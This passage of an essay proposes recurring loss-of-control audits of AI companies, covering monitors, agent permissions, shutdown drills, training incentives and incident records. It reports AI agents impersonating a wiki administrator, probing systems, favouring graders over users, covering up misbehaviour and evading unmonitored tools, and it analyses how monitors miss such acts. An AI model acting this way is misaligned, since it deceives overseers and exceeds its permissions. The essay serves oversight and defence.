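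But regular reviews need not wait for standards, because they can provide the evidence on which standards are later based. METR's pilot had no agreed standard for judging the four companies, but it still produced facts about their agents' permissions. Repeating it would show whether those permissions had become narrower or broader. The chemical industry also began before its measures were settled. Its trade association published its four-tier indicators eighteen years after OSHA issued the process safety rule.

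Reviewers can already check some facts, such as whether a company monitors all its cybersecurity evaluations. Cotra is right that such facts are not enough to estimate the overall risk, but they are still worth knowing.

Evaluators who review a company repeatedly could keep a small set of measurements fixed and spend the rest of their time on whatever looks most worrying. The fixed measurements would let them compare one review with the next. If they asked only the same questions each time, they might miss a new danger, and the company would learn which answers look good.

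Cotra also writes that it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems might suddenly begin to improve themselves much faster. If that is right, reviewers would not know enough to issue a certificate that covers a whole year. They could still report what they found on a given date and which changes would make them reconsider.

The lack of standards causes more trouble for enforcement. A regulator could reasonably order a company to open its logs, answer questions or repair a monitor that the company had wrongly described as working. An order to stop training a model because its loss-of-control risk was too high would be much harder to defend without an agreed way to measure that risk. But waiting for agreement could be dangerous, so a legislature might give the regulator a temporary power to halt training on weaker evidence, with a quick appeal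 and a deadline for justifying the order.

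## What a recurring loss-of-control audit should examine

Several groups have proposed what reviewers should examine inside an AI company. They agree that testing a finished model is not enough, but differ on whether reviewers should start from open questions or from the company's own claims, how many kinds of risk they should cover, and who should receive the results.

### Open questions or testable claims

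METR's October 2026 proposal would have reviewers examine three subjects. For alignment, they would study the company's internal incidents and ask whether its training may be suppressing evidence of worse misbehavior. For control, they would ask whether the company's agents could get away with causing serious harm. For acceleration, they would estimate how much AI is speeding up the growth of the company's capabilities.

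Apollo Research would start from safety claims that the developer makes and evaluators try to verify or falsify. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely: that training gave no incentive for "subversion" (a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors), that demanding tests found no tendency toward it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that the company would detect reasoning about it. Apollo's team is checking these points at OpenAI.

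The claim about internal use is definite enough that a single recorded attempt would refute it, but proving it is much harder. Suppose a monitor that catches nine in ten attempts checks the records of a million tasks and finds none. The company can then be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3.3 attempts per million tasks (3 ÷ 0.9). At 10,000 tasks a day, there could still be about 12 attempts a year. The monitor may also catch fewer of the attempts that matter most, because a model might try to conceal them.

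Apollo's list partly answers Cotra's objection that companies' safety claims are too vague to test, but it narrows the inquiry. It leaves out how fast AI is accelerating research, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers just to finish a task might not count as subversive. METR's open questions are better for finding dangers nobody has described yet, while Apollo's claims commit the company to specific statements. Reviewers could turn each answer to METR's questions into a dated claim to test at the next review.

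Charnock and colleagues would begin with the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. They too leave acceleration off their starting list. They want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

Brundage and colleagues propose audits with a much wider scope, covering misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company to avoid "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. A loss-of-control audit can leave out addiction, but it needs to cover most of information security, because an agent with a stolen password is also a security problem.

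Four proposed assurance levels describe how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on the company's information and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the company. At level 3, they take still less for granted, and at level 4 they can rule out material deception.

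An audit of loss of control needs to be at least level 2, since much of the evidence is in internal records. If Alder, the more careful of the two hypothetical companies, claimed that its monitor reads every agent log, a level 1 auditor might test the monitor on logs that Alder supplied. A level 2 auditor could also search Alder's internal records and interview its engineers. Only a level 4 auditor could rule out a second set of agents that Alder had deliberately hidden. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading companies.

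### Auditors on the company's own staff

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues for a permanent team inside the company that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Most listed companies already divide risk management in a similar way. The teams that make the products manage the risks, specialist teams advise and challenge those teams, and internal auditors check whether the arrangement works.

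Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett also acknowledges that internal audit slows work, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability to recognize bad practice.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. They judge that model audits give the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities but cost the most, go out of date fastest and interfere most with releases. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay accurate longest. These ratings are reasoned judgments, not measurements. They also see advantages in having a chief auditor on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists.

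Internal auditors are well placed to keep records current and pursue overdue repairs all year. But BP's auditors did similar work at the Texas City refinery, and managers left unfixed many of the problems these auditors found. Outside reviewers should therefore retest a sample of the internal auditors' work and publish their own conclusions.

### Ten subjects and the evidence for them

The proposals and the earlier cases suggest ten subjects for a recurring audit.

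| Subject | Question | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Models and internal uses | Which models does the company have, and what does each one do? | Agents are running that the company has not listed |
| Strongest internal model | What can it do, and how does it tend to behave? | The company's risk assessment relies on an older, weaker model |
| Training and incidents | Has training rewarded misbehavior or hidden it? | Staff noticed a reward for forbidden behavior and left it in place |
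| Monitoring | How much agent activity do monitors read, and how much misbehavior do they catch? | Nobody monitors one group of agents, and nobody decided to exempt it |
| Permissions and shutdown | What can agents reach, and can staff stop all of them? | A harmless test program survives a shutdown drill |
| Changes | Who approved each change that affects safety, and why? | A manager approved a change after it took effect |
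| Reliance on AI | Which research and safety work do people still understand and check? | No employee can explain how an important safety test produces its score |
| Earlier findings | Has the company fixed them, and do the fixes work? | A problem that the company marked as fixed is still there |
| Power to stop a project | Who can halt it, and do they have enough time and information? | The person on call needs permission from the manager responsible for the deadline |
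| Staff channels | Can employees safely tell reviewers what worries them? | A contract forbids staff to talk to reviewers |

Most of these findings concern something the company doesn't know, has described wrongly or has failed to fix. Reviewers can record them without an agreed limit on acceptable risk.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, it asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that the company's safety argument depended on. METR could not publish the answers, but even confidential answers are useful because a later reviewer can compare them with the records. A company's policies and organization charts mainly show what it intends, so for every subject, reviewers also need logs, incident records or interviews that show what happened.

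### Models, uses and abilities

Reviewers should request a list of every model in training, storage or use, including versions without safeguards, so that they know which models to ask about. The list should give the date staff began using each model and the work it does. A list of products would not be enough. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype behind most of the July attack, so a list of its products would not have included it.

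Reviewers can check this list of work against records of computing power. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers have robust tools to detect internal agents that egregiously misuse computing power. But small discrepancies are hard to interpret. If a cluster supplied 1,000,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month and the listed work accounts for 990,000, the missing 10,000 could be about 14 chips running nonstop. That gap is too small for a frontier training run but large enough for a few stray agents, so reviewers also need lists of agent sessions and active passwords.

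Reviewers should test the strongest internal model themselves, with access to its raw reasoning and the tools staff give it. Some tests should run many agents at once, since the July agents achieved more together than single agents probably would have. They should also request the company's own results, including unpublished ones. For example, in 2025 METR received the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below its autonomy threshold.

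A company's safety argument may rely on a model's weakness. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's relied on Opus 4's unreliability at long tasks. If a company still uses such an argument after its staff have switched to a stronger model, the auditor should record a finding, even if the new model later proves harmless.

### Training incentives and incident records

A finished model provides limited evidence about what its training rewarded. Apollo Research therefore proposes "training-run assessments", which examine how a developer trained a model in the run-up to its release. Reviewers would look at intermediate checkpoints, the practice tasks and their scoring rules, records of the model's attempts, and the example answers it learned from. They would also examine how the developer responded to warning signs.

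OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing systems, which is a good reason to request this material. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes joint research with OpenAI showing that models could increasingly favor the grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed. A test of the final model could detect that preference but would not identify the rewards that produced it.

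METR's question about suppressed evidence is harder to answer. If a model lies in 5% of a company's tests and the company trains it until the rate is zero, the model may have stopped lying, or it may have learned to recognize those tests. Reviewers can ask which tests influenced the training and then use different ones. A rate of 4% on the new tests would mean the training had mostly hidden the problem.

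A developer might not look on its own for scheming that is hard to see in the final model. *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, a forum post making the same proposal, argues that teams may have no product reason to do so. The writer's impression is that alignment work during model development is already rushed and short of resources. Reviewers could check this at each company by asking how many people did the work and how many days they had.

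Reviewers also need the original incident records, not only the company's summary. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, reports that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI apparently knew about this many months before it became public. The agents created an account whose name looked identical to an administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in it. In its summary, a company could accurately say that agents had posted on an outside website and still leave out the impersonation.

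### Coverage and tests of monitoring

A monitor helps only if it reads the activity and flags the problem, and someone then looks at the flag and acts on it. If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time, the company stops about 66% of incidents (0.9^4). At OpenAI, the response to an alarm failed in June and the monitors' coverage failed in July.

Besides comparing agent sessions with monitored logs, reviewers should follow a sample of flags to see what staff did about them. They also need results from independent tests of the monitors, such as those METR staff carried out at Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies and reviewers should keep the details private, but the public report can state how many serious weaknesses the testers found and how many the company has fixed.

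METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) judged that disabling or fooling monitors would be very hard for the models of the time. That judgment depends on what models can do, so testers should repeat the assessment whenever the company starts using a much stronger model. In October, METR recommended protecting the tools that record AI activity as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up misbehavior. Reviewers should therefore check who and what can alter the logs.

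Reviewers should also ask whether any part of training scored the models' written reasoning, even by accident, since that could make the reasoning less useful to monitors.

### Permissions, shutdown and changes

A written policy might limit agents to the access they need, while the software that grants access gives them much more. Reviewers should get the permissions directly from that software, check which task requires each one, and report as a finding any that no task requires. If agents inherit their users' permissions, as they typically did in METR's pilot, an agent fixing a spelling mistake for a senior engineer might be able to change the training code.

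In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They note that AI safety researchers have largely treated the recent incidents as an alignment crisis. Auditors who examine both training and permissions don't have to decide which community is right.

A drill can show whether the company can shut its agents down. With management's permission, reviewers could start a harmless program on an out-of-the-way machine, give it an ordinary agent's password, and ask staff to stop all agents. They would measure how long the shutdown took and whether anyone found the hidden program. At least one drill should be on a weekend, since the June 27 alarm came on a Saturday.

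Reviewers should pick changes from the software's own history and trace each one back to its approval, much as hospital surveyors trace a patient's care. If 5% of changes lacked proper approval, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^60). The chemical industry's requirement to review changes in advance is a useful precedent. An AI company makes too many changes to review them all this way, but it could apply the rule to new agent permissions, changes to monitoring, and changes to how training scores a model.

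*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a forum post, illustrates why training changes should require approval. The post discusses three incidents of accidental training against the chain of thought (CoT), a model's written reasoning, and argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after noticing the error. For Opus 4, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training. Three disclosed errors could also mean that Anthropic looks harder for errors and publishes more than its competitors. A reviewer inside the company could see what staff changed after each error and whether other errors went unreported.

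### AI in research and safety work

*Bare Minimum Mitigations* recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as AI takes over the work. It also points out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful human approval. For example, if agents write 2,000 changes a day and 20 experts can each review 30 carefully, only 600 (30%) can get a careful review, so requiring a person to approve every change may mean little.

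Auditors should request the number of changes per human reviewer and a list of the safety tests that AI wrote, ran or graded. They could pick one test and ask the responsible employee to explain it without help from a model. They should also ask whether copies of the same model both do the work and check it, because the copies may miss the same problems.

To estimate acceleration, reviewers need dated scores for unreleased models, along with figures for computing power and staff. They also need the company's private estimates, like the ones that let METR question Anthropic's public wording. Reviewers should report a material difference between public and private estimates as a finding, even if neither is clearly wrong.

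### Repairs, authority and staff

Each review should begin with the findings of the last one. For example, a later reviewer should be able to see how Anthropic answered each objection METR raised in May to Anthropic's argument about automated research. The audited company should give every open finding an owner and a deadline, and reviewers should retest the fixes themselves. The age of the oldest serious open finding is more useful than the number of open findings, because a long list can make the few most important ones easy to miss, as may have happened at Silicon Valley Bank. Serious overdue findings should go to the board automatically.

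Reviewers should request a record of every attempt in the past year to stop a training run, evaluation or internal use of a model, including what the person who tried to stop it knew, who disagreed and how long the decision took. If a company has no such attempts on record, it may have had no serious problems, or its staff may think that asking for a stop is pointless. Reviewers should also compare the number of alarms with the number of people on duty.

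Confidential interviews can help explain such a record. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers, but employees also need a way to bypass those auditors in case senior management has too much influence over the auditors. Reviewers should read employment and departure contracts, check what happened to people who raised concerns, and ask a random sample of staff whether they would use the official channel. A better agreement than Apollo's with OpenAI would let reviewers publish anonymous staff accounts they could not confirm, labelled as such and printed with the company's reply.

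### New permissions between two releases

Alder releases one model on March 2 and the next on September 14. In March, its agents can write only to a scratch area, its monitor reads every log, and a person checks every change before it enters the training code. On May 11, engineers who are tired of finding failed jobs in the morning let agents restart training runs and merge small fixes by themselves. About 2,000 of the 10,000 daily tasks now go through a new tool that nobody has connected to the monitor.

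The model is the same and still oversteps its instructions in one task out of 1,000. Alder used to miss about one incident a day, because its monitor caught nine out of ten. It now misses about 2.8 a day, with 0.8 among the 8,000 monitored tasks and 2 among the unmonitored ones. The incidents in unmonitored tasks also matter more, because the agents involved can change the code that trains the next model.

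| Review | Unmonitored incidents before it ends | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation before the September 14 release | About 250 | Changes in the new model's behavior, possibly including damage from the agents' repairs | The new permissions and the unmonitored tool |
| Yearly review ending November 2 | About 350 | The permissions, the tool, and smaller changes made during the year | Incidents that left no records |
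| Change-triggered review ending May 21 | About 20 | The permissions and the tool | Smaller changes, and any change that Alder does not report |

The March evaluation could not have detected a change that engineers made in May. In September, testers might still find a problem that the other reviews would miss. For example, if an agent's repair had accidentally made the new model more likely to cheat, testers could measure the cheating without knowing its cause. Someone with access to the records would then have to trace the cheating to the repair.

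The yearly review would probably give the fullest account. Reviewers would compare the permissions with last year's and ask why the tool had no monitor. They might also notice that engineers had widened access five times since January. But by then, customers would already have had the September model for seven weeks.

Only the change-triggered review would come early enough to prevent most of the incidents. Reviewers might let the agents keep restarting failed jobs but require Alder to connect the tool and restore human checks on the training code. Reviewing the change before it took effect would also prevent the first 20 incidents, but the engineers would have to wait ten days. That delay seems reasonable for access to training code but excessive for access to a meeting calendar.

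Alder might not report the change, particularly if the engineers considered it a minor repair. A daily comparison of sessions and logs would then be the best protection, because it would show 2,000 missing logs the next morning.

### Cost, secrecy, box-ticking and false reassurance

An audit this broad would take a lot of the company's time. The staff who answer reviewers' questions about monitoring would often otherwise be improving it. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are usually roughly 110 days apart. A review as long as METR's 78 days at Anthropic would take up about 70% of that time, so it would often coincide with preparations for a release.

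Companies can reduce this burden by keeping the records all year and scheduling the governance work away from releases. Reviewers can limit the most intensive work to the companies with the strongest models. The audit would still take significant work, and asking for every document in each category would be a poor use of scarce experts.

The objection about secrets is also serious. Anthropic says some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Attackers can also target reviewers. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key to public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both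 incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

An organization that held secrets from several AI companies would be an even more attractive target. Reviewers can reduce the risk by working on the company's own computers, letting only a few people see the most sensitive material, and ending their access when the work is done. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share confidential information with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Reviewers also need few research secrets to examine most of the ten subjects, though acceleration is the main exception.

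Companies could easily come to treat a list of ten subjects as a form to fill in. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and staff at Texas City checked off safety steps that nobody had carried out. Reviewers can make box-ticking harder by choosing their own samples and keeping only a few fixed checks, such as whether a monitor is switched on.

The most difficult objection is that a favorable audit could make people less careful. If 30% of companies had a serious hidden weakness and audits detected 60% of such weaknesses, the chance that a company with a clean audit had one would still be about 15% (0.12 ÷ 0.82). That is half the original probability, but a board that treated the result as proof of safety might approve permissions it would otherwise have refused. Readers may also overestimate how much reviewers examined. Jurkovic and colleagues stated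 clearly that they had used only Anthropic's own report, but someone who heard only that METR had reviewed the company could easily assume the review covered more.

Reviewers should give the date and assurance level of each conclusion, and the changes that would invalidate it, rather than an overall pass mark. Apollo Research considers its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI essential, and every reviewer should have the same right. If reviewers examined only a fifth of a company's monitors, for example, they should state that figure beside the conclusion.
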